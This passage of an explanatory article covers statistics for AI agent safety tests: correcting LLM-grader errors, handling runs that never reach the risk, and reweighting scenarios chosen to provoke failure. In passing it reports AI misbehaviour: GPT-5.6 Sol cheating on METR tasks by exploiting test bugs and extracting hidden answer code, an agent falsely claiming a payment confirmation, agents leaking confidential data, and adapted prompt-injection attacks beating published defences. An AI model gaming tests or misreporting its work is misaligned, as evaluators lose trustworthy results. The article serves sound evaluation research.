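Lee and colleagues checked their interval on simulated data with 1,000 graded items and 200 labelled ones. It contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was, while the uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few rates. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots, their interval contained the true value 95% to 99% of the time.

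The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no variance formula. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, used it in a study of scientific peer review, which is not a safety test but had the same problem. They asked GPT-5.4 whether pairs of criticisms of a paper made the same point. On 164 labelled pairs, the model recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs, a sensitivity of 87.1%, and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, a specificity of 96.8%. The researchers then repeated these steps 10,000 times:

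1. Draw 82 papers at random from the original 82, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the raw rate of matching pairs.
2. Draw a new sensitivity and specificity, as if they had labelled another 70 matching and 94 non-matching pairs.
3. Apply the Rogan-Gladen correction to these three numbers.

The confidence interval is the middle 95% of the 10,000 results. For criticisms from two different human reviewers, the correction lowered the rate from 6.0% to 3.4%, with an interval of 0.0% to 7.7%. The interval is wide despite 19,901 graded pairs, partly because the specificity was estimated from only 94 labeled pairs. If the grader had raised five false alarms among those 94 pairs instead of three, the corrected rate would have been 0.8%, and with one it would have been 5.7%. For pairs from two different AI models, the correction barely changed the raw rate of 20.7%, because that rate is near the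 point where this grader's false alarms and misses cancel out.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the calibration set contained no pairs of human criticisms, so they had to assume that the same error rates applied to those pairs. If the grader had made no false alarms among the 94 pairs, their bootstrap would have shown no uncertainty about the specificity, just as it shows none about the failure rate when a small test has no failures. The imaginary observations in Lee and colleagues' formula avoid this.

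### Using a random sample of labels

Testers who label a random sample of the test's own runs can use a different correction, which doesn't require separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It is called PPI++, a refinement of prediction-powered inference (PPI), and it starts from the failure rate that humans found in the sample:

corrected rate = human rate in sample + λ × (flag rate in other runs − flag rate in sample)

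If the grader flagged more runs in the sample than elsewhere, the sample probably contained more failures than usual, and the second term lowers the estimate. The weight λ determines how far to trust the grader. With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and λ = 1 gives the original PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the variance is lowest when:

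λ = n/(n + m) × covariance(human label, flag) ÷ variance(flag)

Here m is the number of labelled runs and n the number of others.

Suppose humans label 40 of the 120 invented runs and find six failures, or 15%. The grader flagged five of those six failures and two of the 34 harmless runs, a flag rate of 17.5%. It flagged 11 of the other 80 runs, or 13.75%, which is 3.75 points lower. The best λ is about 0.46, so the corrected rate is 15% − 0.46 × 3.75 points, or 13.3%.

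A more intuitive method gives the same number. In the sample, five of the seven flagged runs and one of the 33 unflagged runs were failures. Applying these shares to all 18 flagged and 102 unflagged runs gives an estimated 12.9 + 3.1 failures, or 13.3% of the 120 runs. Chen and colleagues prove that with yes-or-no labels this method and PPI++ are equally precise in large samples, and that no other method can be more precise without further assumptions. If the grader gives a score, such as a rating from 1 to 10, estimating the share of failures at each score can be more precise than PPI++.

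The Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise. The typical errors below are for the invented test, with 40 random labels, a true rate of 13.3%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and they treat the runs as independent:

| Method (invented test) | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.4 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 7.5 points |
| PPI++ | 4.4 points |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than ignoring the grader. The gap is larger with weaker graders. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, using a random 10% of the labels and graders with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide for Rogan-Gladen, which makes the Rogan-Gladen intervals almost useless.

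PPI++ gains this precision by assuming that the labelled runs are a random sample of the runs in question. The calibration set described earlier is not a random sample, because the testers chose to include 20 failures and 80 harmless runs. PPI++ would wrongly pull the estimate towards that 20% failure rate, giving about 18% with the usual choice of λ, while Rogan-Gladen gives 13.3% from the same labels. Lee and colleagues also found that only Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased in simulations where the calibration set and the test had different failure rates.

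The choice therefore depends on how the testers obtained their labels. PPI++ is better for a random sample of the runs in the test, and Rogan-Gladen is better for a set with added failures or one from an earlier test. But with only 120 runs, testers should first consider having people read them all, which removes the need for either correction. Lee and colleagues compared Rogan-Gladen with using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. Even with unlimited graded items, none of the seven graders they tried on Chatbot Arena made the correction worthwhile, although one did on an easier benchmark. The correction is even harder to justify when failures are rare. At a true rate of 5%, Rogan-Gladen with the invented grader would have about twice the variance of the human labels alone.

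### One calibration set for several models

Labels are expensive, so testers may want to measure the grader once and apply the same correction to each new model. This works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on every model. Suppose a new version of the invented agent fails just as often as the old one but hides its failures better, so the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.40. The observed rate falls to 9.7%, which the old correction changes to 6.2%. The testers would wrongly report that the failure rate had halved.

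*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case of this with two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, that answered exam questions. On biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate, but uncorrected scores from each of two language-model graders put it about 12 points behind. Applying the same Rogan-Gladen correction to both models put Gemma 33.0 points behind with one grader and 21.8 with the other, and both 95% intervals excluded zero. The correction made the error worse because both graders were much better at judging Qwen's answers than Gemma's. With one of the graders, J was 0.38 for Qwen and only 0.09 for Gemma.

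Calibrating Rogan-Gladen separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the intervals were more than 90 points wide. PPI++, also calibrated for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimates of Gemma's lead, 13 to 15 points, were too high. Three of the four PPI++ intervals did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before using the same correction for them. A shared correction can still be wrong after passing that check. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the intervals for the difference in J included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 5.7 or 8.9 points behind, with intervals that excluded zero. PPI++ put it less than one point behind, with intervals that included the true value.

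These were exam questions, and safety graders may be more consistent across models. Still, developers often compare a new model with the one before it, and an old calibration would mislead them if the new model had become better at hiding or explaining away its failures. At least some new labels are therefore worth collecting for each model.

### Putting bounds on the grader's errors

When the calibration set has few labels, chance can make the estimated sensitivity or specificity implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this problem by keeping both of the grader's error rates within set ranges. Its method, constrained maximum likelihood, estimates the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together. It picks the values within those ranges that make the observed human labels and grader flags most probable. For example,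 a labelled failure that the grader missed has probability r × (1 − Se), and a flag on an unlabelled run has the probability given by the first formula in this section.

In principle, testers could set bounds on the grader's errors without human labels, for example from past experience with it. Shen and colleagues instead calculate the bounds from the human labels, as 75% Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior, so their version still needs a labelled sample. Without labels, the flags give only the observed rate, and the bounds can give a range of failure rates but no single best estimate.

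The gains are modest. On data sets of toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, which reduces the typical error (its square root) by less than 5%. A version that splits the items by the grader's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, and the typical error by up to about 16%. Both versions helped most when labels were scarce.

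In the invented test with 40 labels, the bounds would limit the false-alarm rate to about 3.5% to 13.7% and sensitivity to about 57% to 91%. The unconstrained estimates of 4.9% and 81% already lie within these ranges, so the corrected failure rate stays at 13.3%. Bounds that are too tight or in the wrong place can add a bias that more data will not remove. When failures are rare, a wrong bound on false alarms distorts the corrected rate much more than an equally wrong bound on sensitivity.

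### Do safety reports make these corrections?

The arithmetic is well established, and epidemiologists have used Rogan-Gladen for decades. They also know when it makes an estimate worse. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Matthias Greiner, which showed that a corrected rate can have a larger total error than the raw one. The evidence on language-model graders is newer and comes mostly from chatbot votes, exam questions and toxic comments. It is much less clear how large or stable a grader's errors are on long records of agent behaviour.

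Fiedler writes that language-model evaluations commonly report raw grader scores without corrections or intervals. This is only indirect evidence about agent safety reports, but it gives little reason to assume a published failure rate has been corrected unless the report says so.

To correct a published rate, a reader needs the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the number of labels behind each. The grader's overall agreement with humans is not enough, because the correction depends on how the errors split between misses and false alarms. In Kim and colleagues' study, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels on 152 of 164 pairs, or 92.7%, with nine misses and three false alarms. With that split, the raw rate of 6.0% is corrected to 3.4%. The corrected rate would have been 7.2% if all 12 errors had been misses, and negative if all 12 had been false alarms.

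## Which runs should count?

Counting the wrong runs can distort a failure rate as badly as grading mistakes can. An agent that can't log in to a company's file store can't leak a file from it. If testers count that run as a success, the agent will look careful even though the run never tested whether it would leak a file.

### Two rates from the same runs

Suppose that in 30 of the 120 invented runs, the agent never reached the point at which it could leak data or exceed its permissions. Perhaps it couldn't find the right file, or it went in circles until it ran out of steps. The grader correction put the number of real failures at 16, and all of them must be among the other 90 runs. The testers can therefore report two rates:

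- Over all runs, the rate is 16 ÷ 120, or 13.3%. This is the unconditional rate.
- Over the runs that reached the risk, the rate is 16 ÷ 90, or 17.8%. This is the conditional rate.

A simple formula connects them:

unconditional rate = share of runs that reached the risk × conditional rate

In the invented test, this is 75% × 17.8%, or 13.3%.

The grader has a specificity of 0.95, so one or two of its 18 flags are probably false alarms from the 30 runs that never reached the risk. Dividing all 18 flags by the 90 runs that did reach it gives 20%, and the grader correction leaves the rate at 20%, which is too high. The testers should either drop the flags from those 30 runs first, or correct the rate over all 120 runs and then divide it by 75%, the share of runs that reached the risk.

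The unconditional rate is the better estimate of how often the current agent would do harm on tasks like these. It should include breakdowns if the agent would break down about as often in real use. The conditional rate measures how often the agent fails when it has the opportunity, which is more useful for comparing agents of unequal skill or thinking about the agent's next version. If a new version reached the risk in 95% of runs and behaved no better once there, its unconditional rate would rise from 13.3% to 16.9%. Testers who looked only at that rate might wrongly conclude that the agent had become more reckless.

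The conditional rate also has a weakness, because the runs that reach the risk are not a random sample. The agent may get stuck mostly in the scenarios where it would have behaved worst. Comparing two agents by this rate can also mean comparing them on different scenarios, because the more able agent gets further in the difficult ones.

The remaining corrections to the invented test concern how often the agent would fail in use, so they keep all 120 runs.

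### How often do agents never reach the risk?

The share of runs that never reach the risky step can be large. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models on 356 tasks in a sealed-off environment with a real browser, command line, file system and messaging tool. In some tasks the user or a simulated colleague tried to get the agent to do harm, while in others the request was innocent but had an easy, unsafe solution. GPT-4.1 graded each run as safe, unsafe, or never having reached the risky step.

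Between 35% and 49% of tasks fell into the last group, usually because the agent could not navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. The published unsafe rates leave these tasks out. Multiplying each by the share of tasks that reached the risk gives the rate over all tasks:

| Model | Never reached the risk | Unsafe, among tasks that reached it | Unsafe, among all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
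| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.7% | 49.1% | 29.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40.3% | 51.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 52.6% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 46.3% | 62.2% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9% | 62.8% | 32.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 65.8% | 36.2% |
| o3-mini | 43.3% | 72.7% | 41.2% |

In runs that reached the risk, DeepSeek-R1 was unsafe about ten percentage points more often than GPT-5. Across all tasks, it was unsafe two points less often, because it failed more often before reaching the risk. A company that chose DeepSeek-R1 based on the last column could lose that advantage as soon as an update made the model better at logging in.

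These figures depend on the grader recognising when an agent has broken down, and GPT-4.1 did this poorly. Two experts labelled a sample of 100 GPT-4o runs and judged that 20.7% never reached the risk, while GPT-4.1 put the share at 42.4%. The grader tended to treat an error message, such as a failed login, as the end of the attempt even when the agent later got past it. It also rated 35.9% of the runs unsafe, compared with 71.7% for the experts. The conditional rate in this sample was therefore about 62% using the grader's labels and 90% using the experts' labels.

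Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that their unsafe rates are lower bounds. They checked only one of the seven models this way, so we don't know whether the grader was equally lenient with the others. With errors this large, a two-point difference between models is little evidence that one is safer than the other.

A fixed rule that checks only whether damage has occurred by the end of the run can't distinguish an agent that avoided the danger from one that never reached it.

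### The Singapore-Korea evaluation

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026), a joint test that deals with this problem more carefully than most. It examined whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work, with no attacker involved. Each institute wrote six tasks, such as handling a refund, booking a flight or writing public help pages from internal records. In one task, the agent schedules a meeting with a partner company and sends everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes from that meeting include an internal remark about possibly suing the partner, which the agent should send only to its own side.

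Both institutes ran all 12 tasks 10 times with each of the same three unnamed agents, for a total of 720 runs. They used the same grader, but each built its own test system. Singapore's system used imitation or locally run tools and stopped a run after 60 steps. Korea's system connected to some live services, including a real Slack workspace, and stopped a run after 150 messages. In both systems, a language model played the user. Singapore's system made the agent and the user take turns, while in Korea's system the agent had to decide when to ask the user something.

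The same language model that played the user also graded the runs, with separate instructions. Each task had 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety. The grader marked a safety criterion "NA" (not applicable) if the action it concerned never happened. For example, if the agent sent no message to a partner, the grader had no message to check for confidential information. The institutes left criteria marked NA out of the safety score.

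Baek and colleagues warn that leaving them out is not enough, because an agent that often breaks down can still get a high score on the few criteria that remain. This happened in an earlier round with a partly different set of agents. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) reports that in Korea's system, the weakest agent met 7.1% of the correctness criteria, and 82% of its safety criteria were NA. It met 59.6% of the 47 safety criteria that remained, and a much more capable agent met 59.5% of 365, so the two looked equally safe. The institutes therefore publish the share of NA criteria next to the safety score. In June the highest share was 19.1%.

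### What the gap between the two systems shows

The June evaluation's strictest measure is the share of runs in which the agent met every correctness criterion and every applicable safety criterion. It ranged from 16.7% to 58.3% in Singapore's system and from 15.0% to 35.0% in Korea's. The table also gives the share of runs with at least one safety failure, among runs where a safety criterion applied:

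| Tasks and agent | Fully correct and safe, Singapore's system | Fully correct and safe, Korea's system | Any safety failure, Singapore's system | Any safety failure, Korea's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's tasks, A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 48.3% | 43.3% |
| Singapore's tasks, B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 0% | 1.7% |
| Singapore's tasks, C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 45.0% | 52.5% |
| Korea's tasks, A | 21.4% | 20.0% | 53.6% | 60.0% |
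| Korea's tasks, B | 36.4% | 31.7% | 40.0% | 47.1% |
| Korea's tasks, C | 19.2% | 18.3% | 63.5% | 62.0% |

Korea's system looks much harsher in the two ranges almost entirely because of agent B's results on Singapore's tasks. Agent B was fully correct and safe in 35 of 60 runs in Singapore's system and 21 of 60 in Korea's. Everywhere else, the two systems' results differ by no more than five points. Agent B's gap comes almost entirely from more mistakes on the tasks themselves in Korea's system, not from leaks, since it had no safety failures in Singapore's system and one in Korea's.

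The 23-point gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is hard to attribute to chance, although it is the largest gap in six comparisons. If the goal is to estimate how well agent B would do these tasks in a real office, at least one of the systems is biased, but we can't tell which from these results.

The evidence that the test system affects safety failures is much weaker. Safety failure rates differ by at most 7.5 points between the two systems, which chance could easily produce with 50 to 60 runs on each side. But a real difference of ten points could also go unnoticed in samples this small. The comparison also can't detect bias common to both systems, because they used the same tasks and the same model as grader and simulated user. An error in any of these could have shifted both results together.

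The gap was larger in the earlier round. The best agent was fully correct and safe in 39.4% of runs in Singapore's system and 8.2% in Korea's. Singapore AISI attributes this gap to differences in set-up and in the software connecting the agents to their tools. The institutes changed some of the agents and tasks before the June round, so the smaller gap in that round does not prove that their systems had become more alike.

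The strict measure is also a poor guide to safety. An agent can fall short by scheduling a meeting on the wrong day, or do the whole task correctly while leaking data. In one of Singapore's tasks, a pushy customer asks about a delayed laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's system, two of the agents met every correctness criterion in all 10 of their runs but broke at least one safety criterion every time.

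### Faults in the grading and the simulated user

People checked a tenth of the runs. They agreed with the grader on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in Korea's. A run has about 11 criteria on average, so errors on a small share of criteria can affect a larger share of runs. In Singapore's sample, the grader and the human agreed on every criterion in only 33 of 36 runs (91.7%, with a Wilson interval of 78% to 97%).

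Some disagreements were about whether the agent had reached the risk. In one run, the agent was supposed to summarise a list of software issues and remove any sensitive data, but it read only the titles. The grader marked the run as safe because the agent had never opened the sensitive text. The human marked the criterion NA because the agent had not shown that it could remove anything. The run is not a failure under either label, so the unconditional rate stays the same, but the human's label raises the conditional rate by taking a harmless run out of the denominator.

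An agent's own account is poor evidence of how far it got in a run. In one flight-booking run, the agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that had never appeared, then added two flights to the calendar. Baek and colleagues recommend judging a run by the recorded tool calls and their results. Their grader used these records and generally detected when an agent claimed to have done something it had not.

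The simulated user also made errors. In one booking run, it made up a confirmation number and flight times after the agent had said it couldn't find the reservation. In another, it said it would finish the booking itself. A run that ends this way provides little evidence about the agent, so testers should count it as broken, not safe. Giving the simulated user more background about the task made it invent details less often.

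In about 5% of Singapore's runs, mostly with agent B, the simulated user started acting as the assistant. These runs generally recovered after a few turns, and the mix-up did not seem to affect the scores.

### When can testers leave a run out?

Leaving out a run shrinks the sample but doesn't bias the failure rate if the reason is unrelated to how the agent would have behaved. A power cut is usually unrelated, but a step limit may not be, because an agent that keeps trying forbidden workarounds is probably more likely to reach it. Testers should write their exclusion rules before they see the results, since they will be tempted to look harder for faults in runs where the agent failed.

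If a scenario is broken in every run, for example because nobody loaded the confidential file, testers should drop all of its runs. Dropping them changes the mix of scenarios. If the testers in the invented example dropped one routine scenario with no flags, the observed rate would rise from 15.0% to 16.4%, even though the agent behaved the same way.

Cheating is harder to deal with. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, ran into this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It was measuring capability, so it counted successes instead of safety failures. METR reports a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

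GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. It exploited bugs in the test or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
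|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a model this capable.

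In a safety test, cheating may be the behaviour the testers want to detect. An agent that opens the grader's hidden files has acted outside its permissions, so leaving out that run would remove a real failure from the count. If the agent cheated harmlessly and skipped the risky step as a result, the run belongs with those that never reached that step.

A second capability test, from December 2026, had both an interrupted run and a set-up error. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network that the models, with their safeguards switched off, tried to break into. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. Leaving out that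 run is reasonable and makes little difference, since counting it as a failure would lower the success rate from 100% to 92%.

The set-up error matters more because leaving out individual runs can't fix a fault in the network that all the runs used. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, a router fault let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer machines. The result is still informative, but it instead measures how often the models succeed when they start partly inside the network. Mathur reports that the institute plans to test starting points both outside and inside the network in its next version.

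### Worst-case bounds for excluded runs

Testers can easily show how much their exclusions could matter. They first count none of the excluded runs as failures, and then all of them:

lowest rate = failures ÷ all runs started

highest rate = (failures + excluded runs) ÷ all runs started

The gap between the lower and upper bounds equals the share of runs excluded. In Singapore's system, agent C hit the step limit in 8 of its 60 runs on Korea's tasks, and the institutes left those runs out. It had a safety failure in 33 of the other 52, or 63.5%. Counting the 8 excluded runs as safe gives a lower bound of 33 in 60, or 55.0%, and counting them as failures gives an upper bound of 41 in 60, or 68.3%.

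These bounds don't account for sampling error. To include it, testers can take the lower end of the confidence interval around the lowest rate and the upper end of the interval around the highest. With Wilson intervals, this gives 42% to 79% for agent C on this fixed set of tasks.

Exclusions matter most when failures are rare. If an agent fails in 2 of 1,000 completed runs and another 20 runs crash, the failure rate across all 1,020 runs is 0.2% if none of the crashed runs count as failures and 2.2% if they all do. Testers can often narrow this range by reading the records of the incomplete runs. For example, if the agent leaked data before a crash, the run is a failure however it would have ended.

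The conditional rate of 17.8% is correct for all 120 runs only if the 30 that didn't reach the risk would have gone much like the other 90. Suppose the invented agent had reached the risk in all 120. Its failure rate would have been 13.3% if it had behaved safely in those 30 runs, and 38.3% if it had failed in all 30.

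## How is a rate adjusted when scenarios were chosen to provoke failure?

The corrected failure rate of 13.3% applies to the invented test's mix of scenarios, half pressure and half routine. To estimate the rate in real use, the testers have to replace that mix with the one users would produce.

The adjustment is simple arithmetic, but it requires knowing how often each kind of situation comes up. It also works much better for accidental failures than for attacks, because an attacker picks whatever situation makes the agent fail.

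### Selection can push the rate up or down

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Developers use debug testing to find faults they can fix, so it deliberately favours hard or suspicious cases. Acceptance testing measures how often a system will fail in its intended use, so the cases should reflect that use. Scenarios written to provoke failure belong to debug testing, and a failure rate based on them will usually be higher than the rate in everyday use.

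Some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once every 5,000 years. Removing 100 such faults would prevent only 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

Selection can also make a rate too low, especially in tests of agent hijacking, where someone hides instructions in an email, file or web page hoping that an agent will obey them. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), most security evaluations of agents use a fixed attack strategy. Real attackers change their approach when one fails.

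Attacks developed for a specific model can greatly raise its measured failure rate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers at the center, which is part of NIST, then developed new attacks for this model on some of the tasks and tried them on others, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings.

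*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern across 12 published defences. The attack success rates first reported for most of them were near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

Adapting an attack to a defence doesn't always make it succeed more often. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adapted attack on a defence called Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. That result covers one hand-made attack, so a more persistent attacker might still do better.

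Whether a hijacking rate is too high or too low therefore depends on the rate you want to estimate. CAISI's 81% is closer than 11% to what a determined attacker could have achieved against that model. But it would greatly overestimate how often the agent goes wrong when reading ordinary email, since few emails contain an attack.

### Scenarios that an earlier model failed

Developers often build tests from cases that an earlier model handled badly, as OpenAI does for some of its hardest tests. A new model may then look better even if it is no safer. The old model may have failed some scenarios because they were hard and others by chance, and chance failures usually don't repeat. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

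We can calculate its size for the invented test, where the overall observed rate is 15% and the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.3. If testers rerun a scenario with the same agent, the rate they should expect is:

expected rate = overall rate + reliability × (observed rate − overall rate)

With m earlier runs of the scenario, the reliability is mρ ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ). With one earlier run, the reliability is just ρ, or 0.3, so if the agent failed that run, its expected failure rate on the scenario is 15% + 0.3 × (100% − 15%), or about 40%. If testers tried many such scenarios once, kept the ones the agent failed and reran the same agent on them, the failure rate would fall from 100% to about 40% with no change in the agent.

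More runs reduce the effect. With ten runs, the reliability is 0.81, so the invented scenario with seven flags should get about six next time.

Testers can remove this bias by rerunning the old model on the chosen scenarios and comparing the new model with those fresh runs. The comparison may still be unfair because the scenarios target the old model's weaknesses, and the new model could have just as many weaknesses that they don't test. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found that language tests built to defeat one model lowered that model's score more than other models' scores. The ranking of models could also change depending on which model the tests were built to defeat.

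Cacioli's *Beyond the Mean* (2026) shows how misleading a test built from old failures could be. He gave 2,000 exam questions ten times each to two versions of a small model, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Overall accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 38.6%. Among the questions Llama 3 answered correctly at most 20% of the time, Llama 3.1 did clearly better on 163 and clearly worse on none. Among those Llama 3 answered correctly at least 80% of the time, Llama 3.1 did worse on 105 and better on none. A test made only from Llama 3's failures would have shown a large improvement and missed nearly all the losses.

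The pattern looks starker than it should because Cacioli left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Regression to the mean doesn't explain all of it, since Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while improving in the other three subjects. The safest comparison between two models uses scenarios that testers chose without seeing either model's results.

### Weighting each group by its share of real use

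The standard correction for an unrepresentative mix is post-stratification. Testers sort the scenarios into strata, which are groups of similar scenarios, and estimate a failure rate for each. They then weight each rate by how common that kind of situation is in real use:

corrected rate = sum of (stratum's share of real use × stratum's failure rate)

In the invented test, the grader correction turns the observed 23.3% for pressure scenarios into 24.4%, and the 6.7% for routine ones into 2.2%. If pressure situations make up 1% of real use, the corrected rate is 0.01 × 24.4% + 0.99 × 2.2%, or 2.4%. Other shares give very different results:

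| Pressure share of real use (invented test) | Corrected rate | Part due to routine scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.3% | 1.1 points |
| 20% | 6.7% | 1.8 points |
| 10% | 4.4% | 2.0 points |
| 5% | 3.3% | 2.1 points |
| 1% | 2.4% | 2.2 points |

The 2.4% estimate is imprecise because almost all of it comes from four flagged runs in the routine scenarios. With a specificity of 0.95, the grader would flag about three of the 60 routine runs even if the agent never failed in any of them, so the estimate depends on about one extra flag. With three routine flags instead of four, the corrected rate would be 0.2%, and with five it would be 4.6%.

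After the grader correction, the Wilson interval for four flags in 60 runs is 0% to 14.6%. If we hold the pressure rate at 24.4%, the overall rate could be from about 0.2% to 15%. Even this range assumes that the runs are independent and that the testers know the grader's error rates exactly.

Before quoting 2.4%, the testers should at least read the four flagged runs and a sample of the unflagged routine ones. Any further runs should go almost entirely to routine scenarios, preferably new ones. The textbook rule gives each stratum runs in proportion to its share of real use times the standard deviation of its results, which here assigns more than 95% of the runs to routine scenarios. In the original test, the testers put half their effort into scenarios that make up 1% of real use, which was sensible for finding out how the agent fails but poorly suited to estimating the failure rate in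 real use.

Weights change the overall failure rate only when the strata have different failure rates. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) varied the assumed mix of two reading tests. GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one and 55.2% on the other, so its weighted average falls from about 87% to 59% as the share of the harder test rises from 10% to 90%. The same change made little difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5's average. The shares were illustrative and not drawn from real usage.

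### When testers know how they sampled

Post-stratification gives every run in a stratum the same weight. If testers draw each scenario at random with a known probability, they can calculate a separate weight for each one. This is importance weighting:

weight = probability of the scenario in real use ÷ probability of the scenario in the test

The corrected rate is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs. A scenario that appears in the test ten times as often as in real use gets a weight of 0.1, which cancels the extra appearances.

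DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* explains how the assurance company uses this method to test vehicles and drones in simulation. DNV draws some cases from a region where failures seem likely and the rest from ordinary operation, which limits how large the weights can get. If half the cases come from ordinary operation, no weight can exceed 2.

Pinterest measures how common certain content is by sampling items with known probabilities. According to *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026), sampling only in proportion to views would have put about 80% of the items in the lowest score group and only about 2% in each higher group. Pinterest's design favours high-scoring items, so every group makes up at least about 7% of the sample, and weights then correct for the oversampling.

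Unequal weights usually come at a cost, because runs with tiny weights add little information. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights

Suppose the 60 pressure runs in the invented test get a weight of 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 and the 60 routine runs get 0.99 ÷ 0.5 = 1.98. The effective sample size is then about 61, because the pressure runs carry almost no weight. Allowing for the repeated runs of each scenario would reduce the effective sample size to roughly 17.

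*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), which deals with simulated consumer panels, suggests that weighting is acceptable if the effective sample size is more than 10% of the actual one, and advises caution between 1% and 10%. The invented test passes easily at 51%, before allowing for repeats, but its result still depends on four flags. The measure depends only on the weights, not on how many failures the testers saw. It can also be too pessimistic, because sampling more heavily from a region where nearly all failures occur makes the estimate more precise, which is why DNV does it.

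Hand-written scenarios rarely have sampling probabilities, because nobody can say how likely a tester was to think of a particular story about a tight deadline and a locked folder. Testers can get known probabilities by drawing tasks at random from a usage log, much as OpenAI replayed past coding tasks. Otherwise, they have to use strata and assume that the scenarios in each stratum resemble real situations of that kind.

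This assumption can easily fail. In the invented test, three of the four routine flags came from one scenario. If that scenario is trickier than most routine work, the rate for the stratum is too high, and changing the stratum's weight will not fix it. Even small differences in wording can matter. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

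Weighting cannot account for a situation that the test leaves out, because there is no result to weight. Suppose 5% of the invented agent's real work involves instructions from two managers who disagree, and no scenario covers this. The agent might fail in none of these cases or in all of them, so if the 2.4% is right for the other 95% of its work, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.3% to 7.3%.

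### Where the weights come from

Usage logs are the most direct source of weights, but Zhao notes that important kinds of task may be too rare to count reliably, that privacy rules may restrict access, and that user feedback is selective. Logs from an old product can also be out of date, since people may give a more capable agent different work.

Testers need to sort the log in the same way as the scenarios, which can be difficult. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested agents that read official hazard warnings for chemicals, and divided the chemicals into those with one warning and those with several. They point out that nobody could sort a real log this way without first knowing the right answers, so a deployed version would need to sort by something visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule.

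Even a good log gives uncertain shares if it is short. Tunctürk and colleagues provide a formula for a log of M tasks, of which m belong to a given stratum:

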